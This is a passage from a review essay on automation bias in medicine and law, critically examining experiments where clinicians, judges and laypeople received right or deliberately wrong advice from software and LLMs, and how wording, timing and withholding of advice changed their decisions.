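Correct alerts prevented most of the missed errors. But students using software that failed to warn them missed 28.7 percentage points more errors than students with no software support, probably because they took the lack of an alert to mean that a prescription was safe. The false alarm may also have drawn their attention away from the error, because both always appeared for the same patient. Testing missing alerts and false alarms on separate patients would distinguish these explanations.

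The students overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient already took the medicine regularly or needed it for a particular condition. Some who overrode wrong alerts wrote that the drug reference listed no such interaction. So some students did check the alerts, but many had trouble telling when the software was right.

No real patient was at risk, and the students had little prescribing experience. The alerts were also wrong for half the patients who had them, far more often than "occasionally" suggests. The experiment shows that faulty alerts can cause both kinds of error, but a hospital can't use it to predict how often its own doctors will make them.

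### What makes over-reliance more or less likely

Goddard cites several studies in which complex tasks or heavy workloads increased reliance on software, and one suggesting that time pressure does too. But in another study, people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because the difficulty led them to inspect the data more closely. People may be more careful when a task is visibly hard than when it is dull and often interrupted.

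Lyell and colleagues found no clear effect of interruptions or complexity on automation bias, but this result is weak evidence about a busy ward. Their complex cases had 17 pieces of information and eight medicines, compared with six and three in the simple ones. But without alerts, students missed errors in 48.3 percent of the complex cases and 45.8 percent of the simple ones, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. The interruptions were also mild, because students came back to a screen that showed their unfinished order.

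Experience in the job usually reduces automation bias. Goddard reports that more experienced doctors tended to rely less on decision support and to recognise wrong advice more often. In a study of skin lesions, doctors were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. But one study found that familiarity with a particular piece of software made people monitor it less closely.

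Evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, though Goddard cites two other studies in which a similar measure worked. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* covers experiments with students and commercial pilots in which those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. Reminding judges that they are legally responsible for the sentence might therefore achieve little.

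The kind of mistake the software makes also affects whether people catch it. Goddard describes a study that found no automation bias in computer-aided detection, where software marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software's false alarms generally differed from people's own, so the people reading the images could dismiss them fairly easily. A wrong cultural flag would seldom be as easy to dismiss, because mourning is a plausible explanation for hearing a dead mother's voice even when it isn't the right one.

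Checking also takes effort, and people may accept a wrong suggestion to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. The researchers could randomly assign the extra work but not people's views of AI, so only the first result is good evidence of cause and effect.

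A student in Lyell's experiment could check an alert by opening a drug reference. The psychiatrist can't look up what the voice means to this woman and has to ask her, and perhaps her family. To check why the defendant looks at the floor, the judge might have to ask questions through a lawyer or adjourn. If effort discourages people from making corrections in an annotation task, it could discourage psychiatrists and judges even more.

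### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

When software improves, each remaining error is more likely to get past the person using it. Part of the reason is that deferring to the software becomes more reasonable. Suppose a psychiatrist answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the software answers 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

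software right, psychiatrist wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

software wrong, psychiatrist right: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The software is therefore right in 69 percent of disagreements (0.18/0.26). If its accuracy rises to 99 percent, it is right in 96 percent of them. A psychiatrist with no other way to tell who is right should defer in both cases, but has much less reason to look for other evidence when the software is 99 percent accurate. A psychiatrist who always defers accepts every error the software makes and, under these assumptions, would have judged most of those cases correctly unaided.

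Checking also finds errors less often when software is more reliable. A person who checks every message will find an error fairly soon if the software is wrong one time in ten, but may check for weeks without finding one if it is wrong one time in a thousand. Goddard cites several studies in which people monitored a system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and some in which lower reliability led to better monitoring.

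A more accurate system can be safer even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical example, software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. An improved version makes only 10 errors in the same number of cases, but its users catch just 10 percent, so 9 get through. The chance that an error reaches a patient rises from 20 to 90 percent, yet fewer patients are harmed. The improvement would do net harm only if the share of errors that users missed grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank, or if the remaining errors were much more serious.

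Software in laboratory experiments is usually wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to study. Skitka's monitor failed in 12 percent of events, and Lyell's alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. These frequent errors may have made participants warier than users of a dependable product, in which case the experiments understate how readily people accept a rare error. But participants also had less reason to be careful, because their mistakes would harm nobody.

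### Whether professionals behave the same way

Many of these participants were students, and more recent experiments on AI often recruit people paid to do small online tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI that explains its recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no expertise or stake in the answer, who judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

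When experts did their own kind of task and still showed automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible, because people who earn a small fee per task do best by finishing quickly. But the studies also differed in their software and in the difficulty of their questions, and many of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future. The survey also sorts the nine studies into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten.

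Some experiments have found strong automation bias among experts doing familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

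| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar effect in Goddard's own experiment with general practitioners, some of whom switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because of wrong advice. The effect therefore persists when doctors do tasks from their own jobs, though neither experiment involved real patients, whose presence might make them more careful.

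Professionals may also defer no more to software than to a person. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants saw numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the studies, and in the third, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, at least in that setting, but the civil servants could still have trusted both sources too much.

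## Trials of doctors given wrong AI advice

The software in most of the older experiments gave an alarm, an alert or a single rating. An LLM can give a doctor several possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and the reasons for a wrong diagnosis may read as well as those for a right one. In recent studies of doctors using LLMs and other AI tools, estimates of how often wrong advice misleads them range from about 7 percent to more than half. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

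### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could use the usual reference sources and could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

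*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan the researchers registered in advance, describes the main score. Doctors earned points for naming three possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
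|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both scores reflect more than the number of misdiagnoses. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis could lose reasoning points for the diagnosis, the evidence and the next steps. For the top choice, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0, according to the trial record on MedPath. A fall of 18 percentage points in this score could therefore mean that another 18 percent of answers were wrong, or that another 37 percent gave a reasonable alternative instead of the best diagnosis.

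The averages also understate the effect of a single error, because they include the three cases with sound advice. If doctors did equally well on those cases in both groups, the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, at about 28 points per case on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the errors, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points per case. These figures are rough, because a doctor who caught one error might also have stopped trusting the sound recommendations and lost points on those cases.

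The 20-hour course clearly did not make the doctors immune. But every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. (The same group has since tested a colour signal meant to reduce the problem, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

Both groups had ChatGPT's advice, which was correct for one group and partly wrong for the other, so the trial doesn't show how similar doctors would have done without AI. If they would have scored 85 percent, the same as the group given correct advice, then correct advice added nothing and the errors lowered scores by 12 points. If they would have scored 73 percent, the same as the group given partly wrong advice, then ChatGPT did no net harm even with errors in half its recommendations, and correct advice raised scores by 12 points. If they would have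 scored 65 percent, even the partly wrong advice helped overall.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much, so the result may not be specific to AI.

One more group of doctors would settle whether the AI label made a difference. They would get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but be told that the advice came from an experienced colleague. If their scores fell as far as those of the doctors who thought it came from ChatGPT, the label made no difference. A group with no advice would also be useful, but to test a different question, whether doctors are better off without the software.

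Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice led to much worse diagnoses. The label had no clear effect on the diagnoses, although the radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI.

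That result supports the objection, as do the studies in which civil servants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. But giving too much weight to ChatGPT's opinion is still a problem, even if a doctor does the same with a colleague's. If doctors are no more deferential to AI than to people, reminding them that the advice comes from a machine will probably do little. A hospital would do better to reduce the AI's errors or make them easier to spot.

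Gaube and colleagues also found that 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate. They call these doctors susceptible, but each doctor received inaccurate advice on only two cases, and some of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where readers often miss them. The study had no group that worked without advice, so there is no way to know how many of these doctors would have misdiagnosed both cases anyway.

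### Errors doctors would have made anyway

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The software showed the doctors these suggestions in a randomly assigned group of consultations and stored them unseen in the rest.

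The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57 percent). Doctors also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations where it was hidden (40 percent), so the 57 percent figure alone would overstate automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3 to 37), which could be due to chance.

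Doctors' answers may have matched the assistant's suggestions, even when they never saw them, because both were based on the same conversation. If a doctor forgets to ask about a recent journey, the assistant lacks that information too, and both may reach the same wrong answer. A psychiatrist and an LLM given the same notes about the bereaved woman could agree for similar reasons.

Seeing the suggestions helped doctors overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62 to 75 percent. The cases were deliberately hard and the doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would otherwise. One co-author works for the company that makes the assistant.

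*Augmentation or erosion?*, a small eye-tracking study of breast screening, found a larger effect when the AI missed a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. These additional misses are omission errors, and difficult images alone cannot explain them because the readers examined the same images unaided. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so readers in an ordinary clinic would see such cases far less often.

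### Right answers that doctors gave up

Researchers can also separate the effect of advice from errors doctors would have made anyway by recording the doctors' judgements before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

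The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. They defined automation bias as moving from the right side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided judgements, or about 7 percent. In another 29, a correct AI estimate moved a specialist from the wrong side to the right one.

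By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the aided estimates were closer to the true percentages on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because estimates can get closer to the truth in most images and still cross the 25 percent line in the wrong direction in a few.

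Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately, by working out how much weight the specialists gave to each number:

aided estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Leaving aside the full model's constant and its allowance for differences between specialists, a specialist who first estimated 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would answer about 29 percent. If the true figure was below 25 percent, this counts as both automation bias and anchoring. The study therefore measures the two separately, but they may not be separate mental processes.

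A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, because someone with two independent and equally good estimates should roughly average them. Poor AI estimates also pulled the specialists' answers, though less strongly than good ones, and this is better evidence of bias. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, but the number of overturned judgements was 19 in both conditions. No group repeated the task without AI after two weeks, so some estimates near 25 percent may have crossed that threshold through ordinary inconsistency.

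Incorrect AI advice may mislead students more easily. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case, then gave them an AI chatbot and let them rank again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but a student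 who changed an answer because of the chatbot and called it influential was answering accurately. To find out whether students can tell the difference, researchers would have to ask them whether the change was an improvement.

### Right advice that doctors turned down

Trials with planted errors are designed to detect when doctors trust AI advice too much, but doctors can also harm patients by rejecting good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both errors in the same doctors. They switched answers 64.3 percent of the time when their first answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, and kept their first answer 64.6 percent of the time when it was right and the LLM's was wrong. They therefore rejected good advice and followed bad advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third of the time.

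Helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. At those rates, doctors must have received good advice that could correct them nearly three times as often as bad advice that could mislead them. If doctors responded the same way to a less accurate LLM, the ratio of helpful to harmful changes would be lower.

When doctors judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. This comparison doesn't establish that the citations caused the differences, because the doctors themselves decided whether a source was supportive, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to think a source supports it.

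An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose most of an LLM's benefit by relying on it too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have written poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

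Doctors don't always resist good advice this much. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 77 American radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4 and compared them with 24 who had no LLM. Some of the diagnoses were wrong, but the researchers had not planted any errors. The radiologists gave the same answer as GPT-4 between 75 and 94 percent of the time when it was right, and between 25 and 80 percent when it was wrong, depending on how it presented its answer and whether its explanation was sound. The researchers didn't record what the radiologists thought before seeing GPT-4's diagnosis, so these figures include radiologists who would have given the same answer anyway.

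Some figures for the rejection of correct advice come from how physicians ranked AI answers, rather than from whether they followed them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked three answers to each of 315 cases without knowing which model had produced which answer. One answer came from an agentic version of OpenAI's o3, which could use tools such as literature searches and calculators while it worked on a case. The others came from o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a correct answer ranked second or third as aversion.

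| | Wrong answers ranked first | Correct answers not ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Ranking at random | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The bottom row follows from having three answers and only one first place, and is not from the study. When all three models were wrong, one still had to come first, which counted as over-reliance. When o3 was correct both with and without tools, at least one of its correct answers had to count as distrusted. The 52.9 percent is therefore weak evidence of whether doctors reject good advice. The low figure of 4.6 percent, though, suggests that the physicians recognised good answers from the model with tools. But they made no diagnoses of their own and didn't have to act on any answer, so the study measured which advice they preferred, not how far they would have followed it.

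### Why the estimates differ so widely

The same behaviour can produce very different figures. Suppose a psychiatrist makes 200 yes-or-no diagnoses with software that is wrong in 40 of them. Unaided, the psychiatrist would get 24 of those 40 right. After seeing the wrong advice, the psychiatrist changes 12 of the 24 correct answers and keeps all 16 wrong ones, which already agree with the software. When the software is right, the psychiatrist is right 90 percent of the time.

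| What researchers might count | Result for this psychiatrist | Study that counts in a similar way |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers overturned, as a share of all diagnoses | 12 of 200, or 6% | Rosbach and colleagues |
| Loss of overall accuracy compared with sound advice throughout | 90% to 78%, or 12 points | Qazi and colleagues |
| Loss of accuracy on the 40 cases compared with no advice | 60% to 30%, or 30 points | The eye-tracking study |
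| Right first answers overturned, as a share of those that met wrong advice | 12 of 24, or 50% | *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* |
| Gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice | 90% to 30%, or 60 points | Dratsch and colleagues |
| Final answers that match wrong advice | 28 of 40, or 70% | Spitzer and colleagues |

All of these figures are correct, but a hospital that read "6 percent" would probably make a different decision about the same software than one that read "70 percent." For patients, the most useful comparison is between doctors' accuracy with and without the advice, across both the cases where the software is right and those where it is wrong. This psychiatrist loses 12 correct answers to bad advice, so the software's value depends on how many errors it corrects in the other 160 cases.

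Two of the six figures also depend on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong in 100 of the 200 cases and the psychiatrist behaved the same way, the 6 percent would become 15 percent and the 12-point loss would become 30 points. The other four would not change. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of one group's recommendations, so the 14-point loss they found does not predict the loss from software that is wrong one time in twenty. At that rate, a loss of about 28 points per flawed case would lower the average by only 1.4 points, provided doctors did not trust the better software more.

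The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced some of the most striking figures, partly because it measured how much radiologists' accuracy differed between right and wrong AI advice. For inexperienced radiologists, the difference was 60 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the AI error rate in the experiment as far above that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in a clinic.

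Planted errors may differ from real ones in kind as well as number, because researchers choose them so that there is a definite mistake to find. An LLM's own mistakes may be cruder, or may resemble the ones doctors already make, as the Spanish consultations suggest. Recording doctors' first judgements shows who changed their mind, but it may also make them slower to do so by committing them to an answer.

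Doctors might be more careful with real patients than they were in these experiments, but in a clinic they might also have less time to check the AI's advice. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, with no patients present or waiting.

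## Experiments on the wording, timing and display of prompts

The same advice can do more or less harm depending on how software presents it. Researchers have compared instructions with descriptions, shown advice before or after people made up their minds, withheld advice that was probably wrong, and added explanations or colours. Ideally, such a change would help people tell good advice from bad (their sensitivity), but it might only make them more or less willing to follow any advice (their criterion).

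### Telling people what to do or describing the case

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how 438 clinicians and 516 other people responded to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

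One group received no advice. The other four saw output from the language model GPT-2, either an unbiased version or one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Some of these participants read a recommendation to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence.

The table gives the odds of calling the police for African American men compared with white men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary didn't mention. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

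| | Clinicians: African American | Clinicians: Muslim | Others: African American | Others: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. If clinicians called the police for 40 percent of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51 percent of African American men in the same situation. Medical training did not clearly reduce the effect of the biased instructions.

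An instruction to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, and had at least as much effect on the other participants. Descriptive flags had no clear effect on the other participants, whether or not the model was biased. The gentler wording therefore made these people less willing to follow advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. In Nadis (2022), *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam explains that a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation", but people may also have paid the flags little attention.

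Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's, which might mean they were better at telling good advice from bad. However, a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts that difference at the edge of what chance could produce. The biased model also flagged more calls, and the researchers suggest that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police so often. A similar calculation shows that the fall in the racial disparity among clinicians, from 1.54 with instructions to 1.12 with flags, could also be due to chance. The evidence that flags reduced the religious disparity is stronger.

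The two displays differed in how often a message appeared as well as in wording. Participants who got instructions saw a recommendation for every call, while those who got flags saw nothing when the model predicted low risk. This may explain some of the difference in results.

The mourning flag is also a description, so it might sway a psychiatrist less than an instruction not to prescribe antipsychotics, but descriptions can still mislead. In a later experiment on withholding advice, clinicians saw only scores for how likely each diagnosis was, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy from 62 to 50 percent. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, argues that the information from descriptive systems isn't value-neutral either. For example, the hotline software flagged the risk that a man would be violent, but its designers could have made it flag the risk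 that the police would hurt him.

### A score that changes how much risk matters

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to estimate the risk of release, then weigh it against the harm of jailing someone who may be innocent. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs it. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption with 2,140 US laypeople, who made simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans.

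In an earlier experiment with 83 law students, showing a risk score led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant. The experiment couldn't show whether the score changed the students' estimate of the risk or how much importance they gave to risk. Green and Chen separated the two effects by comparing decisions made with and without the score about people whom participants considered equally risky.

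The score made participants' predictions more accurate, so it improved discrimination between high-risk and low-risk cases. But it also changed the decisions they made at a given level of perceived risk. In the pretrial cases, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent.

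The pretrial result may reflect reasonable judgment. People who are unsure of their own estimate may hesitate to act on it, and a score that makes the estimate more reliable gives them a reason to act more firmly. This wouldn't explain the lending result, where participants became less willing to lend even to applicants they considered low-risk. That looks like a steering effect, because information about one applicant's risk is no reason to tolerate less risk in general.

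Judges may have firmer views than laypeople on how much risk to accept. But if the effect extends to courts, a message about averted gaze could change how a judge interprets the defendant's posture and also make the judge give remorse more weight in sentencing. Researchers would miss the added weight if they only asked whether the judge now considered the defendant remorseful.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

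Officials who use risk software often see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge better if they do so before seeing the software's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements, and to rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants responded to the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the rest gave their own judgement first.

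In the third case, 66 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. This comparison measures the harm from the advice, not the benefit of judging first, because people can't be misled by advice they haven't seen. To measure the benefit, we need to compare the groups after both had seen the AI's assessment. At that step, accuracy fell to 43 percent in the group that judged first and was 34 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

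With the wrong assessment on the screen, 25 of the 150 people agreed with it, 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". Counting only full agreement would have shown a small effect, although the AI had evidently made people less sure of a correct verdict.

Seeing the AI first seemed to help when it was right. Of those who saw it first, 63 percent judged both of these cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged without it. The order determined whether the AI could improve or worsen the initial judgement, but there was no clear sign that judging first helped people recognise the AI's mistakes.

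A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result for wrong advice. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's assessment rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had. Once both groups had seen the wrong advice, about 30 percent of each group judged all three such cases correctly. The benefit of seeing correct advice first was no longer clear.

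These participants were laypeople, but professionals may have related difficulties. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

Other experiments also support having people make a judgment before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice followed it less and did better than those who saw the advice first, but they still sometimes followed it. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted pretrial risk most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the risk score and another afterwards.

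On the other hand, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. These findings are compatible if people hold on to an answer once they have committed to it, whether or not it is right. A psychiatrist who has already recorded a psychotic disorder might resist a misleading flag about mourning, but might also dismiss a useful one.

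### Prompts that force a pause

In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) designed three prompts to make doctors stop and think. They built them into a prototype of the AI software that eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark use to find diabetic damage to the retina. One prompt asked doctors for an initial view before they saw the AI's findings, one asked them to justify their decision, and one asked them to consider the opposite conclusion.

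The six ophthalmologists who evaluated the prototype recognised the danger of anchoring. They generally thought the pauses might keep them focused through the working day, but they worried about the added time and disagreed about whether their diagnoses would improve. The study recorded their opinions, not their diagnoses, so it can't show whether the pauses helped them tell right advice from wrong. Some may also have overestimated their own accuracy, since a few believed it couldn't improve.

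The concern about time is understandable. Bach and colleagues report that Denmark's 383 ophthalmologists were responsible for almost 700,000 patients in 2018. If each patient had one examination a year with a one-minute pause, each doctor would spend about 30 hours a year pausing.

Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's doesn't always take longer, though. Bach and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists saw an AI's reading of an X-ray either immediately or after giving a provisional diagnosis. They took a similar amount of time either way. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and considered it less helpful. The lower agreement shows that they were less willing to follow the AI, but not that they were right when they rejected it.

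The Danish doctors thought that pauses would be most useful in complex cases. Showing pauses only in those cases would save time, but the software would have to identify the cases correctly, and doctors might assume that a case without a pause was simple. If a pause appears every time, people may learn to click through it. In *Professional role and hierarchy shape adherence to electronic alerts*, a study of alerts about laboratory tests, heads of service followed 19.9 percent of alerts and residents followed 9.6 percent, and adherence declined over time.

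### Withholding advice that may be wrong

Another approach, selective prediction, withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

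The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose whether a clinician saw every score or a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message saying that the model was deferring to the clinician. To make this more realistic, they also withheld a few correct scores, which made up about 11 percent of the withheld scores.

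The table covers only the decisions for which the second version withheld the AI's score. The last two rows are rough calculations from the error rates, not results from the study.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
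| Sensitivity, d' | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Criterion, c | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Withholding the wrong scores recovered about half of the lost sensitivity. It also left clinicians more reluctant to treat than they were without AI. They gave unneeded treatment about as often as they had unaided, but failed to give needed treatment as often as when the wrong scores were shown. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

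Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores for the other conditions may also have distracted them. Either way, withholding advice can affect clinicians' decisions in ways that having no AI does not. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were as accurate with selective prediction as without AI (61 percent). Among the others, accuracy fell from 64 percent without AI to 55 percent with selective prediction. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with the software may not explain the difference.

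The benefit of selective prediction is less certain than the study's title suggests. The main statistical tests compare each version of the AI with no AI, not the two versions with each other, so the improvement from 50 to 55 percent could be due to chance. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. Hospital software would have to estimate which scores were wrong, and would probably show more wrong scores and hide more right ones.

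### Explanations and lists of alternatives

An explanation could help a doctor find the flaw in a wrong diagnosis, or make that diagnosis more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats for GPT-4's advice in a study of 101 radiologists, who each made 20 assessments. Those with GPT-4's help saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

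| | Little or no explanation | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
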